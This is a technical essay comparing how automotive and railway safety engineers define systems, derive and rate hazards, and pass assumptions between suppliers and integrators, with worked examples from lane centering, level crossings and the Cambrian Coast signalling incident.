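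**Assumptions.** Metrolinx requires the system definition to state the assumptions that limit the risk assessment and the steps the team plans to take to validate them. For example, the team might assume that traffic never queues across the track and plan to check this by counting vehicles at peak hours. If a function differs from an existing reference version, the team has to state and justify the difference. According to the Office of Rail and Road, a proposer who does not yet know the conditions of use assumes the intended or most likely environment and records it. Whoever puts the system into use then compares the assumption with the real conditions. That may be a different organisation, so the record has to be clear to people outside the original team.

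**Scope of system hazard analysis.** The last section sets out what the hazard analysis will cover. Metrolinx's list of minimum contents has no separate entry for this scope and refers engineers to further guidance. The omission seems a weakness, because the later work depends on the scope more than on almost anything else in the document.

Metrolinx treats the definition as a live document until the project is complete. The team issues it in phase 2, adds the system architecture in phase 5, and updates it again in phase 10, before acceptance. The definition should give an independent safety assessor a good understanding of how the changed system will perform its functions.

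### A completed description

The *System Description* (2026) from EU-Rail, the EU's rail research partnership, is a practical example of what an engineer can write. It describes a generic rail automation system. It has many of the same fields as a phase 2 definition, although it is a cybersecurity document and is not presented as one.

The intended use, stated in three sentences, is to automate train movement, protect trains from safety incidents and so allow people and goods to travel safely. EU-Rail includes signalling equipment and its supporting services within the system boundary, and excludes the company's office systems, the internet and public clouds. It divides the functions into those needed to operate the system, such as speed and brake control, and those for diagnosis, maintenance and engineering. The diagnosis, maintenance and engineering functions matter because a technician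 who updates the software or restores a backup can affect the trains.

The assumptions about location are the most instructive part. EU-Rail distinguishes central buildings, regional buildings, trackside cabinets, and trains. It assumes that cabinets meet at least class RC2 of a European standard for burglary resistance, that doors to rooms with critical equipment have access control, and that cameras cover those rooms. It notes that some outdoor cabinets have no room or building around them. A railway that wants to use the description can check each of these statements at its own sites, which it could not do if the text had only assumed that the equipment was secure.

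Because the system is generic, each railway must supply its own maps, site plans and wiring diagrams. Neighbouring automation systems and older components that lack the specified protections need a separate risk assessment. The document would also need more detail before engineers could use it for safety. It mentions staff mainly as people who need access to the system and does not describe how signallers or drivers would run trains after a failure.

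### How the two definitions differ

The car and railway documents differ mainly in how they treat people. A carmaker does not employ its drivers and cannot retrain them, so engineers leave the driver outside the item and rate controllability instead. A railway trains its signallers, drivers and technicians. Its engineers can therefore reduce a risk with a procedure, provided the definition records who will follow it and what training they need. The railway has no such control over the public at a level crossing, where its engineers face much the same difficulty as a carmaker's.

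The documents also treat assumptions differently, as the table shows. Its ISO column follows the 2011 lists.

| | Item definition in ISO 26262 | System definition in EN 50126 and CSM-RA |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One or more systems that implement a function of the whole vehicle | Anything from a complete railway to a component, or a change to one |
| Required contents | Purpose, functions and modes; constraints; legal requirements; similar items; known failures; elements; interactions; operating scenarios | Purpose; functions and elements; boundary; interfaces; environment; safety measures; assumptions |
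| People | The driver is outside the item and exchanges forces and information with it | Human elements can be part of the system, but operators are outside a technical system |
| Procedures | No separate entry | Operating rules and staff competence belong in the definition, as elements or as environment |
| Maintenance | No separate entry | Part of the operational context; Metrolinx requires conditions, support and staff skills |
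| Interfaces | Functions and interactions exchanged with other items | Also the points where organisations must manage a risk together |
| Assumptions | Entries for the item's expected behaviour and its effects on other items | An entry for assumptions that limit the risk assessment; Metrolinx requires steps to validate them |
| Usual author | The carmaker, often with a supplier | The proposer of the change; in the hourglass model, the duty holder for the railway and the supplier for its equipment |
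| After the hazard analysis | Engineers record safety goals separately | Engineers add the new safety requirements to the definition |

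## Deriving hazards from the definition, and the hazards it leaves out

Once engineers have an item definition, they can start the HARA. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment based on Electric Power Steering* (SAE International, 2022) follows the usual order of identifying potential hazards, identifying hazardous events (hazards in particular driving situations), and assigning an ASIL to each event.

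ISO 26262 leaves the method for finding hazards to the engineers. Many use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which they check each function in the definition against a list of guide words, such as "more than intended", that suggest ways it could go wrong. NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (2018) includes the complete tables from one such study in its appendices.

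### From functions to malfunctions

The NHTSA analysts listed 24 functions of a generic lane centering system, from switching on at the driver's request to storing data, and applied seven guide words to each. IEC 61882, the international guide to the method, suggests eleven but allows analysts to adapt the list. The table shows the results for one function, which calculates how hard to steer to return the car to its intended path.

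| Guide word | Malfunction | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of function | The system calculates no correction | Too little correction |
| More than intended | It calculates too large a correction | Too much correction |
| Less than intended | It calculates too small a correction | Too little correction |
| Intermittent | It calculates the correction only some of the time | Either |
| Incorrect direction | It calculates a correction to the wrong side | Too much correction |
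| Not requested | It calculates a correction when the car is already on its path | Too much correction |
| Locked function | It calculates the same correction wherever the car is | Either |

Both hazards end with the car leaving its lane or the road while the system is on. The analysts found three others: the system switches off without warning, the driver and the system hand over control badly, and the system interferes with other systems in the car.

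The analysts identified 153 malfunctions across all 24 functions, and 113 of them could lead to at least one of the five hazards. None of the six malfunctions in storing data could lead to a hazard, while all seven in calculating the steering torque limit could.

These figures also suggest how much an incomplete definition can leave out of the analysis. Four of the 24 functions are not in every lane centering system: detecting other vehicles, reading road signs, detecting features such as guardrails, and determining the type of road. Together they account for 27 malfunctions, 25 of them hazardous. If the definition of a car with these functions omitted them, the team would have a table of 126 malfunctions and no sign that any were missing. The five hazards would probably still appear, because other functions lead to them too, but the team would have no reason to ask what happens when the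 car misreads a sign for a sharp curve. The NHTSA analysts warned that their own list was not exhaustive and that it depended on the item definition, the interpretation of the guide words and the analyst's judgement.

The choice of guide words can also leave gaps. None of the seven clearly covers a correction of the right size and direction that comes too late. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres in half a second, which can take it over the line in a curve.

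The analysts covered lateness with another method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), in which engineers list the commands that a controller or a person can give and ask in which circumstances each would be unsafe. The lane centering module can adjust the car's position, switch itself on, and switch itself off or pause. The driver can switch the system on, switch it off, and resume steering. The analysts asked what would happen if each command were missing, too early, too late, too strong, too weak, too long or too short, given factors such as whether the driver was attentive and what other systems were requesting. They identified 48 unsafe control actions, each linked to at least one hazard.

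One of these came from a safety feature. The analysts had assumed that lane centering at Levels 1 and 2 switches itself off when its sensors find that the driver is not attending to the road, as products on the market did. According to the owner's manual for one system, this happened within five seconds. But if the driver really is inattentive, nobody is steering once the system switches off. Using STPA, the analysts identified the absence of any steering input as a separate hazard, then merged it with bad handovers. They could find it because their description included both the automatic switch-off and the driver's attention.

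### From malfunctions to ratings

Engineers rate a hazard in particular driving situations. For lane centering, the NHTSA analysts built these situations from four speed bands, six types of road, whether the driver is manoeuvring, and whether pedestrians are present. They used 48 of the 96 possible combinations, dropping impossible or irrelevant ones such as driving faster than 130 km/h on a local street.

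For each hazard in each situation, they identified the crash that could follow and chose the three classes. These are ISO's descriptions of the classes, as Brewer and colleagues reproduce them:

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
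| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain, or death | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

Suppose lane centering switches off without warning at 110 km/h on a divided highway. A crash at that speed could kill (S3), and highway driving is common (E4). The hazard is rated ASIL B at Level 1 automation, where the driver is watching the road and can steer (C1), and ASIL D at Level 3, where the driver may be reading (C3). These classes are illustrative, but the NHTSA analysts gave the hazard the same two ratings.

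A hazard takes the worst rating it receives in any situation, so omitting a situation can make the rating too low but never too high. For example, the four variables for lane centering do not include rain, ice or darkness. A driver who can easily recover the car on a dry road may struggle on ice. At Level 3, adding ice would make no difference because the rating is already D, but at Level 1 it could raise the rating from B to C or D.

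Splitting situations too finely causes a different problem. An annex to ISO 26262 suggests class E4 for situations that take up more than 10% of the car's operating time, and E3 for those that take up 1% to 10%. If a car spends 15% of its time on wet highways, that situation is E4. An engineer who divides it into five speed bands of 3% each gets E3 for every band, and ASIL D becomes ASIL C although nothing about the car has changed. ISO 26262 requires engineers to ensure that the level of detail does not lower the ASIL inappropriately. Choosing that level is partly a matter of judgement, since a braking fault can be more dangerous at one speed than another.

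### Eighteen hazards in four systems

Brewer and colleagues combined the results of four NHTSA assessments, each of which used both HAZOP and STPA:

| System | Driving situations | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Automated lane centering | 48 | 5 |
| Electric power steering | 26 | 4 |
| Steer-by-wire | 14 | 6 |
| Conventional hydraulic braking | 201 | 9 |

Some hazards appear under more than one system, so there are 18 different hazards in total. The analysts adapted the situations to each system, adding variables such as braking force for the brakes. These are the ratings for the steering and braking systems:

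| Hazard | Power steering | Steer-by-wire | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car moves sideways or turns too much, too fast or the wrong way | D | D | B |
| Car moves sideways or turns too little or too slowly | C | D | B |
| Car does not respond to steering | – | D | D |
| Steering assistance stops suddenly | B | – | – |
| Response to steering is jerky or late | – | D | – |
| Steering wheel gives the driver misleading feedback | – | B | – |
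| Rear wheels drag and make the car less responsive | A | A | – |
| Car slows down too much | – | – | D |
| Car slows down too little | – | – | D |
| Car does not respond to braking | – | – | D |
| Car accelerates too much | – | – | C |
| Car accelerates too little | – | – | C |
| Car rolls in an unexpected direction (hill-holder feature only) | – | – | QM |

The first row shows how much a rating depends on what lies outside the item. Stability control can turn a car by braking the wheels on one side. If it does this by mistake, the driver can steer against it, assuming, as the braking analysts did, that the steering works. If the steering turns the car by mistake, the driver has only the brakes, which the steering analysts assumed could stop the car. The same unwanted movement is therefore rated B for the brakes and D for the steering. The B rating also assumes that the wheels do not lock.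 If a braking fault locks the front wheels, the driver cannot steer, and that hazard is rated D.

Each assumption is reasonable on its own, but a single fault might invalidate both. For example, if the two systems share a power supply, its failure could cause unwanted braking on one side and also remove steering assistance. An engineer who looked only at the braking analysis would think the driver could easily compensate by steering. This is a reason to include shared power supplies and signals in both definitions.

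Losing power assistance is rated only ASIL B, mostly because the steering column still lets the driver steer. As NHTSA describes it, a full steer-by-wire system has no column, so a driver who loses the system cannot steer at all. An intermediate system keeps the column as a backup. The definition should therefore state whether the column is present, because "steer-by-wire" alone could mean either system.

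For lane centering, the ratings depend on who is watching the road:

| Hazard | Level 1, and Level 2 with an attentive driver | Level 2 with an inattentive driver, and Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Too little correction, so the car leaves its lane | B | D |
| Too much correction, so the car leaves its lane | D | D |
| Unexpected loss of lane centering | B | D |
| Bad handover between driver and system | B | D (at Levels 4 and 5, only if a person can take control) |
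| Interference with other systems | B | D |

Too much correction is rated ASIL D even with an attentive driver, because the analysts assumed no limit on how hard the system can turn the wheel. Some designs limit the torque, for instance to about 3 newton-metres, so that the driver can override the system. A definition that states such a limit might support a lower rating. However, the system also has to calculate the limit, and all seven malfunctions of that function were hazardous. A team could rely on the limit only if no single fault could both produce the wrong command and remove the limit.

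The ratings for Level 2 depend on how quickly people can take over, and the evidence that Brewer and colleagues collected varies widely. One study of lane departure warnings found that distracted drivers began to steer about 0.7 seconds after a sound or vibration, and that their cars left the lane by at most about a metre. In simulators, drivers who had used automation for less than an hour braked 0.8 to 1.5 seconds later than when they drove manually. Other studies suggest that drivers need about 10 seconds to turn their attention back to the road. An engineer using the 0.7-second figure could argue that a sudden loss of lane centering is usually controllable, but with the 10-second figure it clearly is not.

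This may get worse as the systems become more reliable, because drivers may pay less attention. A fault rated ASIL B could then become ASIL D even though it happens less often. The systems in several luxury cars that *Car and Driver* tested switched off at least once per mile over a 50-mile course. Brewer and colleagues found no definitive evidence that lane centering significantly increased crashes through complacency, and thought such frequent interruptions apparently kept drivers from trusting the systems.

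Above Level 2, the ratings do little to show which hazards matter most, because all five are D. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes a controversial debate about whether the standard is suitable for cars at these levels. The uniform ratings are one reason for doubt. Engineers can still use the method to find hazards and set requirements, but they need another way to decide where extra effort would do the most good.

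### When switching off is safe

For each safety goal, engineers also need a safe state, a way of operating without unreasonable risk. This can be normal operation, reduced operation or switching the system off. For power steering, Brewer and colleagues gave three examples:

- If the sensor for the steering wheel angle fails, the system can stop assisting at high speed but continue at low speed.
- If the rear-wheel steering fails, the system can return the rear wheels to the straight-ahead position and leave them there.
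- If the motor fails, the system can switch off all steering assistance.

The last of these looks just like the hazard "steering assistance stops suddenly", which is rated B. But in the safe state, the system can reduce assistance gradually and it warns the driver, who then knows to expect heavier steering. In the hazard, the driver may notice the loss of assistance only when trying to turn.

Switching off is therefore a safe state only if an attentive driver is ready to take over. If lane centering is steering and the driver is not watching, a warning light and heavier steering do not keep the car in its lane. Brewer and colleagues concluded that switching off the assistance may still be acceptable if another system, such as braking on one side, can steer the car until the driver takes over. Otherwise the steering has to be fail-operational, meaning it keeps its essential functions after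 any single electronic fault. One way to achieve this is to use three controllers that vote, so that two can overrule a faulty third.

The safe states for lane centering differ by level for the same reason. At Level 1, or at Level 2 with an attentive driver, the system can switch off immediately. At Level 3, it needs to give the driver enough warning first. At Levels 4 and 5, there may be no steering wheel, so the car may have to pull over or stop in its lane with its hazard lights on. Stopping in a highway lane is normally dangerous, but Brewer and colleagues thought it might be better than continuing at full speed with faulty lane centering.

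If the item definition says that the steering "assists the driver", the supplier has good reason to choose switching off as the safe state. The carmaker needs to tell the supplier if the steering will also carry out commands when the driver may be looking elsewhere.

### Why railway engineers state hazards at the boundary

CENELEC's *prEN 50126-2* (2012), a draft the committee later abandoned, explained the hourglass model partly with a diagram showing how to define hazards relative to the system boundary. In this approach, a hazard is a dangerous condition at the boundary, where it can affect the outside world. Its causes lie inside the system, and accidents happen outside it.

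Whether open barriers at the level crossing lead to a collision depends on things outside the equipment, such as the number of cars and how well drivers can see the train. The duty holder can therefore analyse the consequences without knowing how the controller works, and the supplier can look for causes without knowing how many cars use the crossing.

The duty holder can also set a limit at the boundary. Suppose it can accept one collision in a billion hours at the crossing, and expects a collision on one in twenty occasions when the barriers are open. It can then accept open barriers once in 50 million hours, whatever equipment the supplier chooses. If the road is busier than the system definition states, and one occasion in five ends in a collision, the limit has to be once in 200 million hours. The error in the traffic description makes the supplier's target four times too lenient, and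 the supplier is unlikely to notice.

A hazard at one level can be a cause of a hazard at a higher level. For the radar manufacturer, the hazard is that the radar reports a clear road while a car is on the track. For the crossing as a whole, that is one cause of a train arriving while a car is trapped between the barriers. If hazards were defined as accidents, the radar manufacturer would have to analyse train collisions, which it knows little about.

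The approach works less well for people inside the boundary. A list of what the crossing does to trains and road users leaves out a technician who gets an electric shock from a cabinet or catches a hand in a barrier machine, so engineers have to treat physical contact during maintenance as an interface too. CENELEC's draft distinguished between empirical and creative methods of identifying hazards. Checklists of past accidents, which are empirical, are useful here because they can prompt engineers to consider a maintenance task that the system definition omits. Guide words cannot do that, since engineers apply them only to what the definition already includes.

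Car engineers also need to decide where a hazard begins. Brewer and colleagues defined the steering and braking hazards by how the car moves, and most of the lane centering hazards by its position in the lane. A car that wanders slightly but stays between the lines moves in a way its driver did not intend, but lane centering has still served its purpose. Whether this movement belongs in the table therefore depends on the purpose stated in the definition.

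### Why a hazard can be missing

The NHTSA analysts listed five kinds of failure or hazard that their lane centering study left out. The reasons for leaving them out differ, and so do the steps an engineer should take for each.

| What the study left out | Reason |
|---|---|
| Fire and other hazards that a malfunction of the electronics does not directly cause | Scope of ISO 26262 |
| Sensors or algorithms that misjudge the road, for example in poor light, although the electronics work | Scope of ISO 26262 |
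| Wrong requests from another system, such as automatic lane changing | Boundary of the item |
| Failure of the steering or brakes to carry out a correct request | Boundary of the item |
| Wrong parts or missed inspections during the car's life | In effect, an assumption that owners maintain the car properly |

Improving the item definition cannot fix a gap in the standard's scope. The team needs another standard for hazards such as a camera losing the lane in low sun or a mechanic getting an electric shock from cutting through a cable, and can usefully name that standard in the item definition.

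A gap at the boundary is less serious if another team analyses the other side, as NHTSA did in separate studies of the steering and the brakes. But lane centering can also use the active differential, which the project did not study separately. A carmaker that used the differential as a backup for steering would have to do that analysis itself. Listing each interface alongside who analyses the system at the other end makes such gaps easier to spot than searching for hazards that nobody thought of.

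Assumptions can remove hazards that are within both the standard's scope and the item's boundary. The NHTSA analysts assumed that lane centering does not change lanes or avoid obstacles, that the design is basically the same at every level of automation, and that the vehicle speed comes from the braking module. As in the power steering study, they noted what follows if an assumption is false. If the speed comes from another component, the requirements apply to that component, and if the system also changes lanes, it needs a separate analysis. The analysts also left safety measures such as duplicate sensors out of the hazard analysis. They called for further analysis once a team has chosen its measures, because these can introduce new hazards. In the steer-by-wire study, NHTSA considered only single faults as causes, so combinations of faults would need further work.

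The assumption that the driver is attentive matters more than any of these, since it separates most of the ASIL B ratings from the ASIL Ds. Engineers who make it can easily treat driver inattention as outside their responsibility because the manual tells people to watch the road. Brewer and colleagues disagreed, and suggested presuming that a Level 2 driver is not engaged unless the car can reliably check.

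Such a check turns the assumption into a function, which then needs its own analysis. Railways have long experience of how such functions can fail. Many locomotives have an alerter, which cuts the power and applies the brakes if the driver does not respond to a prompt, typically within 30 seconds. Alerters have greatly reduced accidents caused by sleeping drivers, but some drivers learn to reset them by habit while lightly asleep. Brewer and colleagues thought that drivers could do the same in a car that checks only for a hand on the steering wheel. A team that adds "the system monitors the driver" to its item definition should therefore describe what the system measures and which kinds of inattention it would miss.

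### What ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 cover

ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers harm from a system that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. Causes include the limits of sensors and algorithms, and foreseeable misuse by drivers or others. ISO published it as a full standard in 2022, after an earlier version, PAS 21448.

Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, applied the earlier version of the SOTIF standard to a generic highway chauffeur, a Level 3 system that drives the car on highways. Like an ISO 26262 team, they began by describing the system's goals, expected uses and authority over the car's movement, but they also described its sensors and nine algorithms. Engineers working to ISO 26262 can leave the choice of sensors and algorithms open during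 the concept phase. For SOTIF they need to know these much earlier because, for example, low sun affects a camera but not a radar.

The highway chauffeur has four hazards:

- The car leaves its lane or the road.
- It changes lanes into a space that is occupied or obstructed.
- It does not complete a lane change and ends up between lanes.
- It interferes with a safety system that should have priority.

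Two of these hazards exist only because the description includes changing lanes. Neither appears in the earlier study of lane centering, where the analysts assumed that the system stays in its lane.

For SOTIF, engineers look for triggering events rather than faults. These are conditions that lead a working system to behave dangerously. In the highway chauffeur study, Becker and colleagues divided them into two types. The first concerns the camera, radar, maps and algorithms, and might include worn lane markings. The second concerns people, including the interface and how drivers recognise, judge and act on a situation. For example, a driver might mistake the audible takeover request for a phone notification. The system has worked as intended, so an engineer looking only for malfunctions would have no reason to list this event.

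Possible remedies include improving the design, helping drivers to take over and restricting the function. If the team restricts the function, it updates the system description to match. For example, if the camera cannot find the lane in heavy rain, the team can exclude heavy rain from the operational design domain.

SOTIF also offers a way to look for situations that no one has thought of. Engineers sort scenarios by whether they are safe and whether they are known. They can test the known unsafe scenarios directly, but they have to search for the unknown unsafe ones, for example by driving long distances or generating random combinations in simulation. This search usefully supplements guide words, which depend on the definition. To judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, a team can compare the system with crash statistics or with how people drive, among other approaches. None of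 these methods proves that the team has found every unsafe scenario.

ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) covers cybersecurity. Engineers who follow it also write an item definition, but they then ask what an attacker might want to reach, how they could reach it, how hard that would be and how much harm it could do. The exposure class in ISO 26262 helps little here, because an attacker can choose to act when the car is going fast on a busy highway.

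Measures against faults may not stop attacks. Suppose the steering module accepts a lane centering command only if the message includes a correct checksum, a number calculated from the message's contents. This catches most accidental corruption, but an attacker who can send messages can calculate the checksum too. The module needs some way to confirm who sent the command.

Cybersecurity engineers also need a longer list of interfaces. An engineer looking for malfunctions might leave the diagnostic port and the wireless connection for software updates out of the item definition because they may play no part in keeping a car in its lane, but an attacker could use them to get into the system.

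Becker and colleagues matched the clauses of PAS 21448 to those of ISO 26262 and combined the two into one process. Extending this to a common description for all three standards seems sensible, since separate teams can otherwise describe the same car differently. If the cybersecurity team lists wireless updates and the functional safety team does not, nobody may ask what happens to the steering when an update starts while the car is moving.

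## Defining a product before its vehicle or railway is known

A company that makes microcontrollers may sell the same chip for steering, brakes and airbags in cars that nobody has designed yet. It cannot write an item definition because it has no item. A company that makes radars for level crossings does not know which roads and railways they will guard. In both industries, the supplier can write down an assumed use and develop the product for it. Someone who knows the real use then has to compare it with the assumed one.

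### Components for an assumed car

Car engineers call such a component a safety element out of context (SEooC). It can be a chip, a piece of software or a subsystem, but not a whole item, because the supplier has no particular vehicle to work from. *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, a paper by Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues on the first edition of ISO 26262, gives this explanation.

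The supplier first assumes an item, with a purpose, operating modes and constraints like those in the clause 5 list. It also assumes the safety goals and requirements that a carmaker would pass down, and what neighbouring parts will send to the component. It then develops the hardware or software much as it would for a real customer. A carmaker that needs ASIL B can use a component developed for an assumed ASIL D, but a component developed for B needs more work before it can go into an ASIL D system.

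*Exploring safety elements out of context* (2026), by the testing and certification company Intertek, lists the documents that the supplier produces, including a requirements specification derived from assumed hazards, safety analyses, evidence that the element meets its requirements in the assumed context, and a safety manual for the carmaker. The *Best Practice Guideline* from the German industry association ZVEI defines the safety manual as a description of the constraints and activities involved in integrating or using the element. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, by the chip maker Microchip, calls the conditions for using a chip "assumptions of use" and makes the system integrator responsible for verifying and fulfilling all of them.

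### Checking a steering motor controller

Suppose a supplier develops a controller for steering motors before it has a customer. It assumes a power steering system in a light car, with the safety goal that the motor must not steer the car unintentionally, rated ASIL D. A carmaker later compares three of the assumptions in the safety manual with its own car:

| Assumption | What the carmaker finds | Result |
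|---|---|---|
| If the motor switches off, an attentive driver can still steer through the column | The car has a column and no automated steering | Holds |
| The supply voltage stays between 9 and 16 volts | The lowest voltage, during a cold start, is 9.8 volts | Holds |
| The car can tolerate a wrong motor torque for 50 milliseconds | The steering is unusually direct, and the car can tolerate only 25 milliseconds | Fails |

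The controller takes up to 20 milliseconds to detect a fault and another 10 to switch off the motor. The total of 30 milliseconds is short enough for the assumed car but too long for the real one. The controller has no defect and would pass all of the supplier's tests, because they use the assumed car's 50-millisecond limit.

According to Embitel, an engineering company, a mismatch like this starts the change management process in Part 8 of ISO 26262. Engineers analyse its impact and choose one of three responses:

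- They accept the difference if it does not matter for the safety goals. Here it does, because the car could swerve before the motor stops.
- They change the item definition or the functional safety concept. For example, the carmaker could limit the motor's torque at high speed, so that a fault takes longer to move the car. Drivers would then get less assistance.
- They change the component. The supplier could make the controller check for faults twice as often, which would cut the total to 20 milliseconds, and would then have to repeat the affected analyses and tests.

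The comparison covers only the assumptions the supplier wrote down. If the supplier assumed the 50 milliseconds but left the figure out of the manual, the carmaker would have no entry to check.

### Three kinds of railway safety case

For electronic signalling, railway engineers follow EN 50129, which covers the evidence a supplier must present. CENELEC published a new edition, *Railway Application* (2026), in May, and countries have until the end of May 2029 to withdraw conflicting standards. The new edition mainly changes subjects such as cybersecurity, software tools and qualification tests, and it keeps the distinction between generic and specific safety cases.

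Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), in its report *Cambrian Coast line* (2019), describes three categories of safety case. For the level crossing with a radar, they would be:

- **Generic product safety case.** The radar manufacturer argues that the radar meets a stated safety target wherever a railway uses it under stated conditions.
- **Generic application safety case.** The company that designs the crossing argues that the radar, barriers and controller together meet a target for a type of crossing, such as one with two tracks and full barriers.
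- **Specific application safety case.** The project team argues that the crossing on one particular road is safe. One part covers the design and the other the physical installation.

Each case can rely on the one before. The crossing designer refers to the radar's safety case instead of proving again that the radar detects a car, and shows that the crossing meets the conditions in that case. A railway with 50 similar crossings would need one product case for the radar, one application case and 50 specific ones, most of them fairly short.

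Generic safety cases also help suppliers sell in several countries. The previous edition of EN 50129 (CENELEC, 2018) defined cross-acceptance as the status of a product that one authority has accepted and others can accept without further assessment. Cross-acceptance applies to generic products and applications but not to a particular installation. In its project checklist, the Irish railway regulator, CRR, allows a specific safety case to draw on generic ones, but only the specific case can support authorisation.

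### Passing duties to the user

A generic safety case holds only if the user follows its application conditions. The radar manufacturer might set three:

1. The controller treats the road as blocked if it receives no radar signal for one second.
2. The installer mounts the radar between 1 and 2 metres above the road.
3. A technician cleans the radar cover every six months.

The crossing designer can meet the condition about the controller once for all crossings of that type. The mounting height depends on the site, so the team that builds each crossing is responsible for it. The maintenance contractor is responsible for cleaning but may never see the radar's safety case, so the maintenance manual has to include the cleaning instruction.

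The same happens between trains and signalling. ERA's *SUBSET 120* (2023) is a European document on the interface between trains and onboard train control equipment. Its January 2022 revision added a constraint "exported" to the vehicle. It concerns sleeping mode, which is for equipment on a locomotive that another locomotive controls. The people responsible for the vehicle have to meet the constraint, although it comes from an analysis of the control equipment.

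Abbott Risk Consulting's *iESM Volume 2* (2022), a railway safety handbook, advises engineers to consider first whether they can design a condition out of the system. For instance, the radar manufacturer might add a sensor that reports a dirty cover. Each remaining condition should have an identifier, a source, a related hazard and a named recipient, and should stay open until the recipient confirms that they understand it and accept responsibility. A user who cannot follow a condition has to work out how this affects the risk, and act if the risk becomes unacceptable.

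The handbook separates assumptions, which someone has to confirm, from conditions, which someone has to carry out. "Trains on this line do not exceed 160 km/h" is an assumption. Microchip's assumptions of use cover both kinds, since the integrator has to verify some and fulfil others. Separating them seems useful, because a fact about the line can change without anyone at the crossing doing anything wrong.

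### Who is answerable for a wrong assumption

| | SEooC in ISO 26262 | Generic safety cases in EN 50129 |
|---|---|---|
| What the supplier assumes | An item, its safety goals and the parts around the component | A type of use and the conditions for meeting a safety target |
| What the supplier hands over | A safety manual with assumptions of use | A safety case with application conditions |
| What the user has to do | Compare the assumptions with the real item | Meet each condition or pass it to someone who accepts it |
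| Where someone judges the whole | The item in the vehicle | The specific application |

In its 2012 guideline, ISO explains that engineers can judge functional safety only for a complete item. An assessment at a supplier's premises therefore has a limited scope and serves as input for the carmaker. The carmaker appoints people to assess the whole item, who recommend accepting it, accepting it with conditions or rejecting it. If a supplier also integrates the item into the vehicle, the supplier takes over the carmaker's role.

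For the steering controller, the carmaker is responsible if the manual states the 50 milliseconds and nobody checks that figure against the car. The supplier is responsible if the controller takes 60 milliseconds when the manual specifies 30. If the supplier relied on the 50 milliseconds without writing the figure down, the supplier is at fault, but the carmaker is still selling a car with an inadequate safety case.

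Railway responsibilities are similar, although they may pass through more organisations. Abbott Risk Consulting advises that no responsibility should transfer until the recipient accepts it in writing. After a handover, the supplier remains accountable for its own past work, and the law and the contract determine which duties the customer takes on.

### The Cambrian Coast line

An incident in Wales shows what can happen when a railway reuses a product without a generic safety case. In October 2017, signalling on the Cambrian lines stopped enforcing temporary speed restrictions. Seven of these were on the coast line to give people at level crossings enough warning of approaching trains.

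RAIB traced the loss to a computer that sends trains their speed limits. The computer restarted itself 10 to 12 times a year, and each restart erased the temporary limits from its memory. A separate system called GEST then reloaded them. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, had designed GEST to safety integrity level 2, while the main computer was designed to level 4. To compensate for GEST's lower level, signallers had to check the reloaded limits on a screen before trains could run again.

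The check was useful only if the screen got its information independently of the reloading process. But one part of the GEST software both reloaded the limits and supplied the screen. When it failed, the limits did not reload, but the screen still showed them as active, so the signallers had no reason to stop the trains. RAIB found that neither the system requirements nor the software specification stated the need for independence. The software engineers in Spain, working from specifications written in France, probably did not know about it.

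Ansaldo STS had adapted GEST from a Spanish product for use in Wales and on a French high-speed line. The safety argument for Wales relied on the French project, with an analysis of the differences. In France, track maintenance staff managed the temporary speed limits from a separate site, and checking them after every restart would have been awkward. The French system was changed so that its main computer kept the limits when it restarted, and no check was needed. The Welsh system kept the original design.

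Lloyd's Register Rail, the independent assessor, noticed that it had no full assessment of the French version and raised this as a finding in its most serious category. Ansaldo STS replied that GEST had no product safety case because the French railway SNCF had not required one, and supplied SNCF's review of the whole French system instead. The assessor accepted this and closed the finding before the French system entered service with its changed design.

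RAIB concluded that a rigorous generic product safety case would probably have exposed the fault. That is plausible, but the engineers' hazard analysis had also missed it, and they could have repeated the mistake in a product safety case. The stronger lesson is that the client, Network Rail, which manages the track, reviewed the documents and did not notice that they omitted critical assumptions and relied on a design that could change.

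Hitachi STS, as the supplier is now called, told RAIB that a product safety case would have been impossible because GEST used commercially available hardware and software. CENELEC's 2018 edition, published too late for this project, allows such equipment if the supplier shows either that safety does not depend on it or that it is reliable enough for its safety functions.

RAIB also recommended that clients document the safety justification they expect from each supplier. According to *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, a summary of the responses, Network Rail reported that it had completed its actions, and the Office of Rail and Road proposed no further action.

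### Conditions that are hard to use

Written conditions solve the problem only if users can manage them. A crossing built from eight products with 25 conditions each starts with 200 conditions, and someone has to find an owner for each. Suppliers may also be tempted to add conditions, because writing one is usually cheaper than changing the product. A strict condition can make a product unusable at sites where it would otherwise work well.

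In *Safety-related Application Conditions*, Bitsch and Gough (2012) discussed these difficulties from experience at the signalling company Thales. They saw these conditions as a way to set clear safety boundaries when different suppliers provide the modules of a signalling system, but creating and using them takes effort.

Vague wording is another problem. "The radar shall be regularly maintained" could mean every month or every five years, so nobody can show that it has been broken. An assessor can check "A technician tests the radar with a reference target every six months and records the result."

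Car suppliers sometimes keep the scope of an SEooC vague for flexibility, according to the abstract of a talk in IQPC's *Conference Day 1*, an industry conference programme. Integrators then have to work out what the element covers and which of its assumptions other elements already meet. For example, a microcontroller maker may assume that an external circuit will restart a frozen chip. The maker of the power supply may provide such a circuit but assume that the microcontroller sends it a signal every 10 milliseconds, which requires software that someone still has to write.

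The problem grows when the supply chain includes several companies. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012), an SAE paper, examined how to divide safety work between a carmaker, its direct supplier and a chip maker. The chip maker's assumption about the car may reach the carmaker only through the steering supplier, who may have neither the information to check it nor much reason to pass it on.

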